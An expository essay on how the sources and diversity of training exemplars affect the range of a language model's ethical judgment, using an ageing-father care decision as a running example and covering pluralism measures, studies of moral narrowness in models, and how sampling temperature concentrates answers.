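# Training on many exemplars and the range of a language model's ethical judgment

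## Imitation, exemplars and what narrow ethical judgment means

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Its ethical judgment, meaning the verdicts and advice it gives on questions of right conduct, comes largely from imitation. Developers train it on books and web pages, on answers that people wrote for the purpose, and increasingly on answers that other models generated. An *exemplar* is any such example of judgment or conduct, whether a text, a demonstration or a verdict with its reasons. Its *source* is the person, community, document or model it came from. A model whose exemplars come from very few sources may learn a single outlook and give it to everyone who asks. One proposed remedy is to use exemplars from many varied sources.

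A woman is deciding, as many people do, whether to move her father into a care home. He is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice since the spring. She works full time an hour away, and he wants to stay in his house. Some people would put his safety first and advise the care home, adding that her own life counts too. Others hold that a competent adult may choose his own risks, and would have him stay at home with paid help. A third group thinks that a child owes a parent care in person, and that he should move in with her. These people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what she should do. Each group has a different *viewpoint*, a position from which one can reasonably answer the question.

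Suppose a developer trains a model on ten thousand letters by one advice columnist. She is humane and consistent, she values independence, and in cases like this one she nearly always recommends staying at home with paid help. A model that imitates her closely will give the daughter the same advice. It will probably also apply her pattern to cases she never wrote about, such as a grandmother who still drives or a brother who refuses surgery, by starting from what the person wants and treating the family's worry as something to manage. The columnist may well be right. But a daughter who would have been persuaded by the argument from duty will not hear it from this model, and neither will anyone else who asks it the same question.

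### Where exemplars enter training

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such run in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and the intermediate versions of this model family. The run used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion more selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then a set of long documents. The ethical exemplars in pretraining text are unlabelled. Forum threads about ageing parents, novels, sermons and care-home brochures all contain judgments about what children owe their parents, and the model learns to continue each text in the style of the original. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that the training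 objective encourages the model to give each answer about as often as the writers of the training text gave it.

Those writers are not a representative sample of humanity. Most developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that leans heavily towards English. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the next steps skew the mixture further. Filters that keep only text resembling Wikipedia favour neutral, third-person English. One widely used multilingual collection holds 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, so it gives a model very little of what Javanese families write to one another about, for example, an ageing grandmother.

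Training after pretraining is called *post-training*. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model imitates chosen answers. Each training item pairs a prompt x with a desired answer y, and training adjusts the model to maximize the sum of log P(y_t | x, y_<t) over all the items. This raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the item is a letter from the columnist, the model becomes a little more likely to write that letter in response to a similar question. The formula contains no term for whether the advice was good, or whether a different letter would have served the reader as well. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that the same objective can teach a model to draft a helpful tutorial or a phishing email.

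In *preference training*, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a single score, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers directly. The preferred answer is the exemplar, but whoever picked it also shapes the result. A letter that recommends staying at home may be better than the alternative on independence but worse on safety and family duty. Bao and colleagues stress that when a single number represents all of these, a high mark on one can hide a serious failing on another.

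One experiment on Olmo 3 shows that a model can learn something from the contrast between two answers that it does not learn from copying the better one. The team took preferred answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and rejected answers from a very small model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. When they fine-tuned a development version of Olmo 3 on the preferred answers alone, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead trained it on the contrast between the preferred and rejected answers, the average rose to 72.9. The benchmarks cover areas such as mathematics, code and knowledge, so the results are not evidence about moral advice.

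Developers arrange these stages differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the sequences for several open models. OLMo 2 goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Apertus 1.5 puts reinforcement learning before DPO and adds a final alignment stage. One experimental line of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning to the pretrained model with no SFT. A program can check a sum, but it can't check a response to the father's case in the same way because there is no answer key. For general conversation, the Olmo 3 team used a language model as the judge instead.

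### The few authorities a model may imitate

Pretraining text has millions of writers, but the number of sources can drop sharply in post-training, mostly because the labour needed for good answers and careful comparisons is expensive.

Some developers hire a small pool of annotators. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University built PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons, with 28 in-house annotators, and that Anthropic used a small group of trained contractors for an early dataset of its own. Recruiting volunteers brings in more people, but not necessarily a wider range of people. OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced project, had over 13,000 contributors in 35 languages, but 89.1% of them identified as male, and their median age was 26, when few people have had to decide where a parent will live.

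Another route is to let a *teacher model* write the exemplars. Stanford's Alpaca, an early case, was trained on instructions that its makers had distilled from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3's smaller reasoning model holds about 2.27 million examples. Roughly 180,000 of them are general chat and safety prompts, the categories most likely to include a question about an ageing father, and Ettinger and colleagues generated the answers to these with one model, DeepSeek R1. Preference data, used later in training, can also depend on one model's judgment. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the winning and losing answers from those of a pool of 23 open models.

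A developer can also write the values down. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people draft a list of principles, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and a model then compares answers in place of human annotators. The rewritten answers become the exemplars, so the exemplars come indirectly from the principles. Anthropic's first such constitution, from 2022, drew on the UN's declaration of human rights, the OECD and Google's AI principles, among others. Ziems and colleagues describe the moral reasoning of these texts as individualist and based on rights. Such a code covers the father's right to choose more clearly than the daughter's duty to take him in.

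### Three kinds of breadth

Calling a model's judgment narrow means comparing it with something wider, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three things one might compare. Under *Overton pluralism*, a model's reply presents all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive without being conclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer, across many replies, as often as some reference population would. Under *steerable pluralism*, the model's reply faithfully reflects a perspective when the user names one.

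In an invented example of the care question, 55% of a country's adults would have the father stay at home with help, 30% would choose the care home, and 15% would have him move in with his daughter. A model could always answer the daughter with a page that sets out all three options and the reasons for each, which would be breadth of the Overton kind. But nobody in the population answers with a balanced page, and if the model always says "stay at home" when she asks for one recommendation, its answers don't reflect the 55:30:15 split. The same model might also fail to argue the case from duty when she asks for it, and give her the balanced page again.

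A second model samples a new verdict for each conversation, so over a thousand conversations its verdicts split 55, 30 and 15 percent, which matches the population well. But each user sees one confident recommendation and no hint that others exist. If the model keeps the same odds when a user asks what filial duty requires, it is not steerable either.

In the third case, perhaps the easiest to overlook, a model recommends staying at home to everyone who asks an open question, but makes an excellent case for moving in with the daughter when a user requests that view. *Default collapse* is the concentration of a model's answers on one viewpoint when the prompt doesn't ask for any. A model can show default collapse and still have good *steerability*, the ability to answer faithfully from a requested viewpoint. Default collapse most affects people who don't know which other view to request.

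Sorensen and colleagues warn that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, and that Overton and distributional pluralism in particular can conflict. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) similarly conclude that the three are related but that success at one is no evidence of success at another. Engineers therefore tend to pick one definition to aim for. For example, *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give several views in one answer. An earlier system had combined a general model with several community-specific ones and needed a further model to merge their outputs.

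Each target has its own weakness. Presenting every reasonable view requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives a model should adopt at all, and a crude label such as "a traditional family" invites stereotypes. Matching a population repeats common opinions even when they are harmful, and someone must still choose whose opinions to match. That choice matters because a model can match the population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. In a hypothetical example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of elderly parents and 20% of adult children favour staying at home, and the groups are of equal size. A model that predicts 20% for the parents and 80% for the children is wrong about both groups, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct.

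A measure of breadth within an answer should also check whether people support the views listed. Wu and Bodhwani propose two ratios: *coverage*, the share of the views people actually support that the model mentions, and *validity*, the share of the model's views that people actually support. A reply to the daughter that discusses the care home, paid help at home and a plan to settle the matter by lot scores two thirds on each. Validity is needed because a model could otherwise look more pluralistic just by listing more options. Paraphrases also need to be merged, or it could do so by repeating itself.

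Replies that differ in wording can still give the same verdict. The daughter might receive five replies: a warm letter, a table of costs, a story about another family, a list of questions for the doctor, and a sober weighing of both sides. They share hardly a sentence, but all five end by recommending that he stay at home with help. A count of distinct words or phrases would rate them as varied. Researchers can instead sort replies by stance. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) does this by prompting a language model to label each reply "yes", "no", "both" or "other". If the question is whether to choose the care home, four of the five replies are a plain "no". The fifth might be labelled "both" because it weighs the two sides, despite its ending. The labels also put paid help at home and a move to the daughter's house under the same "no", though they reflect quite different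 ideas of family, so the number of viewpoints found depends on how finely the replies are sorted.

A model's answers can cluster around one view for good reason. If the daughter asked whether she may empty her father's bank account while he is in hospital, nearly everyone would say no, and a model that always said no would reflect that agreement. Narrow ethical judgment here means reducing a contested question to fewer viewpoints than people can reasonably hold on it. Later sections discuss the evidence that current models do this.

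### Counting examples, sources and viewpoints

The size of a training set is a poor guide to its breadth. The columnist's ten thousand letters are exemplars from one source, and they express one viewpoint on the father's question. Ten columnists who learned from her would be ten sources but might still express that same viewpoint. An anthology of opposed essays is one source with several viewpoints. A teacher model is also one source, and it can provide one viewpoint or several, depending on what its developers ask of it and which answers they keep.

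Annotators' views can also vary more than the data show. Wu and Bodhwani note that respondents cannot choose a view that no candidate answer expresses. If annotators from thirty countries compare two letters, one favoring the care home and the other paid help, the data will not show that some of them would have taken the father in, however many comparisons they make.

Weight matters as much as number. Ecologists met this problem when they compared habitats, since a wood with three species in equal numbers is plainly more diverse than one where a single species makes up nearly all the trees. Their answer was the *effective number*: the number of equally common items that would give the same diversity as the unequal shares one observes. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) puts the reading simply. A system with an effective number of h is as diverse as one made up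 of h equally abundant species. For sources with weights w that add up to one, the usual formula is

D = exp(−Σ w ln w)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the weights, and the exponential converts it to an effective number of sources, D. If three sources supply 90%, 5% and 5% of the exemplars, their terms are 0.095, 0.150 and 0.150, which add up to about 0.394, so D is exp(0.394), or about 1.5. With equal thirds, D would be 3, and with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% it would be 2.8. Adding small sources raises D only slightly. If ten sources instead of two share the last 10% equally, the set has eleven sources but D is only about 1.7.

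A *plural exemplar set* is a set of training examples that expresses several viewpoints, none of which has nearly all the weight. The formula alone cannot show that a set is plural, because it treats every source as wholly different from every other. Three equally weighted columnists would score 3 even if they agreed on everything. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) identifies the same limit in Hill numbers, the family of ecological indices that includes D. These indices account for how common the items are but not for how similar they are.

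*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure for machine learning that fixes this by using the similarity between items. We give each pair of items a similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), put these numbers in a square table, and divide the table by n, the number of items. The eigenvalues of the result are roughly the weights of the separate directions in which the items vary. They add up to one, so they can replace w in the formula above. The score runs from 1, when all the items are identical, to n, when they are all completely dissimilar.

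If three columnists have nothing in common, the score is 3, and similarity between them lowers it. If two agree completely and the third has nothing in common with either, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is about 1.9. If the similarity between the first two is 0.8 instead of 1, the score is about 2.3. Friedman and Dieng show that identical items count as one item with their combined weight. So if we measure similarity by verdict, a set of ninety letters with one verdict and ten with an opposed one has the same score as two letters weighted 0.9 and 0.1, about 1.4.

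That proviso matters a lot, because the user of the score chooses the similarity function. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) classifies measures that work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. Two letters about ageing fathers may have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even if one recommends the care home and the other condemns it. Five paraphrases in different styles may lie further apart. For ethical judgment, the similarity function has to compare verdicts and reasons, and someone has to decide how alike two sets of reasons are.

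Grouping raises the same difficulty. Wu and Bodhwani warn that equal weighting favours whichever perspective happens to be split. If "at home with a daily carer" and "at home with a live-in carer" are listed as separate views and every view gets equal weight, staying at home rises from a third of the total to a half without anyone having changed their mind. A similarity measure reduces this effect because near-duplicates share their weight, but it does not give a single correct count. An example from outside ethics comes from *vibe coding*, the practice of building software by describing it to an AI model. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) measured the visual variety of 73 websites with a version of the Vendi score that gives extra weight to common designs. Comparing full pages gave about 12 distinct designs, while comparing only a shallow strip of each page gave about 16. Sorting the sites into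 six types and applying two older indices gave 6 and 8.

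## How narrow the moral answers of current models are

On moral questions that divide people, recent language models take one side much more consistently than people do and justify it with a narrower set of values. The evidence is fairly good, but most of it comes from one study of English-language dilemmas. Several other well-known results show that models resemble one another, but not that people would have differed more.

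### Verdicts and reasons on real dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison. It used 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge whether they behaved badly. For example, one parent of two asks whether it is all right to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. The dataset also includes the direct replies, which give a verdict and the reasons for it.

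Developers train models on a lot of Reddit text, so a model might simply remember a thread. Models also tend to side with whoever is telling the story. To reduce both effects, the team had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's usual phrasing. They asked the same model three times whether each retelling still looked like a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that it never flagged. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

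Ten models from six families (GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen) then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The measure is the absolute difference between the share of people who found the conduct acceptable and the share of the model's answers that rated it acceptable. If 60% of people accept the refusal to pay and a model accepts it in 95% of its answers, the difference is 0.35.

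Averaged over all the dilemmas, the gap was 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models and larger for the rest. The models agreed with people when nearly everyone gave the same verdict, but the GPT models' gap rose to 0.34 when people split almost evenly. At an exactly even split, a gap of 0.34 means that the model gives the same verdict about 84 times in 100. By chance alone, two groups of 32 drawn from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 0.10 on average, far less than 0.34.

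A person asked the same question 32 times would also repeat herself, and nobody would call her narrow for it, but she doesn't advise millions of people. Russo and colleagues also partly addressed this objection by pooling the ten models into a council and comparing its verdicts with the human ones. The overall gap fell only to 0.22, and on the most divided dilemmas it was still about 0.3. If ten models had each picked a side independently on an evenly split question, their pooled answers would have been about 0.12 from the even split on average, so the models must mostly lean the same way. Assigning the model a different age and gender for each answer, in proportions taken from the forum's users, did not close the gap either.

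The models' reasons were also narrower than people's. The team used a language model to extract the values that each rationale appealed to, then sorted the resulting 3,783 expressions into 60 values. The ten most common values in the models' rationales made up 81.6% of all mentions, while the top ten in the human rationales made up 35.2%. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, but the models repeated the popular ones far more often. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A model that relies this heavily on autonomy will probably answer the daughter much as the columnist would, by starting from what her father wants.

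The top-ten figures make the difference look larger than it is within any one dilemma. The team also measured the spread of values in each dilemma on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. If 1 stands for an even spread over all 60 values, these scores are equivalent to an even spread over roughly 10 values for people and 7 for models. The sorting of values may also have added to the difference. Automatic grouping produced clusters with very little cohesion, which a language model and then five annotators had to repair. People phrase things more idiosyncratically than models do, so some differences in phrasing may have been counted as differences in value, which makes the size of the result less certain than its direction.

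The choice of forum and the age of the models also limit what the study can show. The forum's users write in English, mostly come from Western backgrounds, and enjoy judging strangers. The models that matched people best, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025.

Russo and colleagues also tested whether models could do better when prompted. For each answer, they drew a few values at random, in proportion to how often people invoked them on that topic, and told the model to weigh those. The prompt did not reveal which verdict people favoured. The average gap fell from the council's 22 percentage points to 8. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 to 11. The models could therefore argue from many more values than they usually did, which suggests default collapse in models that are still fairly steerable.

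Users may not ask for more pluralistic replies, though. In a further test, 100 people compared ordinary replies with replies that merged several of these value profiles. They rated the merged replies as clearly more pluralistic but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

### Which moral concerns carry weight

If models repeat popular values, they must give less weight to other moral concerns. Moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, offers one way to identify which ones. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity (also called purity) and, in later versions, liberty. In American surveys, liberals put most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the foundations more equally.

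In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models a set of 116 short scenes that psychologists had already put to a representative sample of Americans. Each scene shows someone violating a single moral foundation. For example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year (loyalty), and a girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders (authority). The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

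Models and people ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order of seriousness. But on average the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The difference was largest for loyalty. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train for directly, but the experiment can't test this or show which stage of training caused the shift.

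These results show where the models' average lies, but little about their range. A model that matched the American average on every scene would still give everyone the same answer. The study does show that the models' default leans away from the concerns that an argument from filial duty would probably draw on, so the models are likely to leave that argument out. The human ratings come from one survey published in 2015, and attitudes may have changed since.

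The companies' models differed from one another in that experiment, and OpenAI's formed a separate cluster. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) found more agreement when they asked models to reason openly. They questioned GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and four others about their ethical principles and gave them five classic dilemmas. When asked to rank five moral foundations, all eight models put care and fairness in the top two places and purity last, and five gave the same order.

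The eight models agreed more on some dilemmas than on others. All eight answered that Heinz, a man who cannot afford the drug that would save his wife, may steal it. Seven would throw a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one, and Mistral's model declined to choose. Only Gemini would also push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. When a lifeboat had room for only eight of nine people, four models left out the artist, three the grandmother and one the sailor.

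Neuman and colleagues rightly call the models' answers broadly convergent, but it isn't clear that people's answers would have varied more. The Heinz story is written to win sympathy for Heinz, since the druggist charges an extreme price and every legal route has failed. Most people also distinguish between pulling the lever and pushing the man in the trolley dilemmas. These dilemmas appear in countless textbooks, so a model may be repeating a familiar discussion of the case. Because no people answered the same prompts, the study can show that models share an ethical style, but not that this style is unusually narrow.

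Models also narrow moral judgment when they share people's preferences but exaggerate their strength. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 replication by Takemoto, in which large models broadly shared people's overall preferences, such as saving more lives. But the models applied these preferences in an exaggerated, almost deterministic way, while people's responses were graded. If 70% of people would spare the younger of two pedestrians, a model that spares the younger one every time matches the majority but never gives the other 30%'s answer. It would still get a perfect score on a measure of agreement with the majority. The replication used models that are now old, but Russo and colleagues report the same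 tendency to default to one dominant verdict.

A model can represent a moral concern such as loyalty and still give it little weight when it answers, so missing concepts may not explain why models leave some concerns out. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside 14 open models for a numerical direction corresponding to each moral foundation. To find the one for loyalty, for example, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenes about loyalty and subtracted the average over other scenes. The directions were distinct and aligned with how people had labelled the moral content of Reddit posts. They were already present after pretraining, and later training altered them selectively. Adding one of these directions to a model's activity as it answered shifted its moral judgments predictably.

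The eight models often opened by saying that reasonable people disagree, but a reply can acknowledge other views without explaining any of them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a measure of Overton breadth, or how many of the legitimate viewpoints on a question a model's answers cover. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes a common framework for model evaluation, reports that scores on this measure had a moderately negative correlation with political neutrality, meaning that models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer views. Training a model to sound balanced may therefore do little for the daughter who needs to hear the case from duty, and might even make that case harder for her to find.

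### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known evidence that models answer alike comes from open-ended requests in general, not ethical questions in particular. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests people had made to chatbots, such as writing a motto or brainstorming ideas. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and compared the replies by the similarity of their embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own replies to one request was above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same sentence, word for word, when asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth.

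In their leading example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. On a two-dimensional plot, the replies formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They conclude that different models converge on the same ideas, and warn that combining several models may not bring real variety. If they are right, a developer who draws exemplars from five teacher models instead of one may gain very little variety.

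Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this evidence in September 2026 in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies. Sculptors, pickpockets and weavers each appeared in 13% to 19%, and many other images appeared less often. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors.) In 2,150 replies that the original team shared with them, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The replies therefore had one dominant image and many less common ones, whereas the original paper had described two clusters. Time also drew some of the least varied replies of the twelve topics they tried.

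This correction doesn't make the models look more diverse. Among the 617 replies that used a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, compared with 2 for two equally common metaphors. The correction does matter for the remedy, because the models already produce other metaphors occasionally and a different prompt might elicit more of them. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea's share of classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance, and many more replies became impossible to classify.

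Their more damaging criticism concerns the threshold of 0.8. A similarity score means little unless we know what score to expect from replies that are not repetitive. Jiang and colleagues reported that replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, though in one version of their paper they call this only a reference for the scale. Any two sensible replies to the same request will score far higher, because they share a subject, a length and a tone. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore took pairs of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, depending on whether the language model or a clustering algorithm was used to identify different ideas.

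Some of the effect survives this stricter comparison. In one of the original tests, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Average similarity within a model was also about 0.81 for both the older and newer models. But neither team has human replies to compare with, so the scores can't show how much the models have narrowed the range of answers. The river is among the oldest metaphors for time, and if 85% of people would also choose it, the models are reproducing human habit faithfully, whereas if only 30% would, the models have narrowed the range a great deal.

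*Artificial Hivemind* does include people as judges. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred replies, and compared their average ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The automatic scores correlated less well with human ratings when people disagreed about a reply, or when several replies were about equally good. Part of this drop is statistically expected, since correlations shrink when the items are close in quality. Still, developers use scores like these to decide which answers a model should imitate, and the scores seem least reliable on the questions where people disagree most.

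### What a test of moral narrowness needs

The most serious gap in this evidence is the lack of replies from people given the same questions and instructions as the models. Such replies are harder to collect than they used to be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but discarded it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. A credible study would need some way to check that people wrote their own answers, such as having them answer in person.

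Comparing a model's answers with people's would also require many people for each question. If 5% of the population holds a view, a group of 32 will include nobody who holds it about one time in five. A model that left out the view would then appear to match the group. With 100 people, the chance of missing the view falls below 1%. The choice of people also matters, since a model could look broad compared with one Reddit forum but narrow compared with a sample that included families who expect to take their parents in.

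The comparison has to cover verdicts and reasons as well as wording, because embeddings alone don't separate the three. Comparing only verdicts isn't enough, since a model could match an even split by choosing verdicts at random.

The test should use questions on which people are known to disagree, with the amount of disagreement measured in advance. Heinz's theft, as usually told, is a poor test because almost any humane adviser would excuse him. Some questions on which people agree are still worth including, because giving a range of opinions about emptying a father's bank account would also be a failure.

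The study by Russo and colleagues comes closest to this design. It has human answers to the same dilemmas, compares both verdicts and values, and separates the contested cases from the easy ones. Its main weakness for a question like the daughter's is that its verdicts can only be "acceptable" or "not acceptable", so it would group people who want paid help at home with people who want him to live with her. A model could therefore match the human verdicts exactly without ever suggesting that he move in.

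## What a model learns from many exemplars, and what sampling keeps of it

In theory, a model trained to imitate exemplars from millions of writers who disagree learns every view among them and is as divided as they are. Much of this variety can then disappear when software draws an answer from the probabilities the model has learned.

### The average of the sources

Suppose a developer collects verdicts on the father's case from many sources. In this invented set, 60% recommend paid help at home, 30% the care home and 10% a move to the daughter's house. The model has to give these verdicts probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃. For each exemplar, training charges a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the verdict in that exemplar. The average penalty is the *cross-entropy*:

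L = −(0.6 ln q₁ + 0.3 ln q₂ + 0.1 ln q₃)

A model that assigns each verdict a probability of one third scores 1.10. One that assigns 90% to the majority verdict and 9% and 1% to the others scores 1.25. A model that matches the exemplars' shares exactly scores 0.90, the lowest possible score. This is because cross-entropy equals the entropy of the exemplars, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the exemplars' shares and is zero only when the two agree. Leaving out a view raises the score most, since −ln q₃ grows without limit as q₃ approaches zero.

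The same holds when each source is itself undecided. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write f_i(y|x) for the probability that source i gives answer y to prompt x. If k sources answer equally often, the model that minimises cross-entropy is

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

which is the plain average of the sources. If some contribute more than others, their shares of the data replace 1/k, so a columnist who wrote nine tenths of the letters gets nine tenths of the weight. A model that samples from this average gives each view as often as the exemplars do. That is distributional pluralism, with the training set as the reference population.

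The result assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. It also describes each view's share of the exemplars, which may differ from its share of the population. If families who take in a parent seldom write about it, their view will be less common in the data than among people, and the model will reproduce the smaller share.

### What temperature does to the average

Before drawing an answer, software can sharpen the model's probabilities with a setting called *temperature*, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

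p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing by the sum of these squares, 0.46, gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The last column of the table uses the effective number from the first section.

| Temperature | Paid help at home | Care home | Daughter's house | Effective number of views |
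|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 6% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

Over a thousand conversations, the advice to take the father in would come up about 100 times at T = 1, 22 times at T = 0.5 and less than once at T = 0.25. At the lowest temperature, nearly everyone who asks gets the most common view, even though the model learned from exemplars with different views.

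Lowering the sampling temperature exaggerates a model's lean toward one verdict, but an exact tie stays a tie at every temperature. If a model gives two verdicts probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at a temperature of 0.25 produces the first one 84% of the time. That is about as lopsided as the GPT models were on dilemmas that split people evenly. Temperature may not have caused their lopsidedness, though, because preference training can also amplify a small majority.

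The table treats each verdict as a single choice, but models apply temperature to one token at a time. As a result, a model can under-represent a popular view that people express in many ways. Suppose the 60% who favour paid help divide equally among three opening words, while the 30% who favour the care home all start with the same one. The care home's opening word is then the most probable, at 30% compared with 20% for each of the three for paid help. Under *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable token and corresponds to a temperature of zero, the model will recommend the care home every time.

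The winner need not be anyone's first choice either. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two sources have different favourites but share a second choice. In the father's case, one adviser might recommend the care home 55% of the time and paid help 45%, while another recommends the daughter's house 55% of the time and paid help 45%. Averaging the two gives paid help 45% and each of the other options 27.5%, so at a low temperature the model always recommends paid help. This may be a sensible compromise, but the daughter would never learn that both advisers usually preferred something else.

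### How a vote can beat the voters

Zhang and colleagues studied this vote because it can make a model better than anyone it imitates. They call this effect *transcendence*, which occurs when a model earns a higher average reward than its best source. The reward is a score for each answer to each prompt.

Their first proposition is that a model sampled at T = 1 never surpasses its best source, because its average reward is the average of the sources' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The second is that a model surpasses its best source at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing its most probable answer.

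Two further propositions describe cases where that happens. In one, a single source knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. The random picks are spread over all the possible answers and the right one stays the most probable, so a low temperature removes the errors. In the other, each of several sources is perfect in its own field and guesses at random elsewhere. The guesses spread evenly, so the expert's answer is the most probable in each field, and the sharpened model does better than any one source as long as the test covers at least two fields. A final proposition links this to voting by showing that as the temperature approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer, or is split equally among several that tie.

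The single-source case matters for the question of many exemplars because the vote depends on errors being scattered, and using varied sources is only one way to scatter them.

To test the theory, the team trained small models on written records of human games from Lichess, a free chess site. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, without seeing a board or being given the rules. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, set to three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at around 1500, well above any of the players they had imitated. At ordinary temperatures, they did not surpass those players.

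Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, sampling at a low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

The third model did not surpass the 1500-rated players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because its data were less diverse. They found that, in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among players rated up to 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same.

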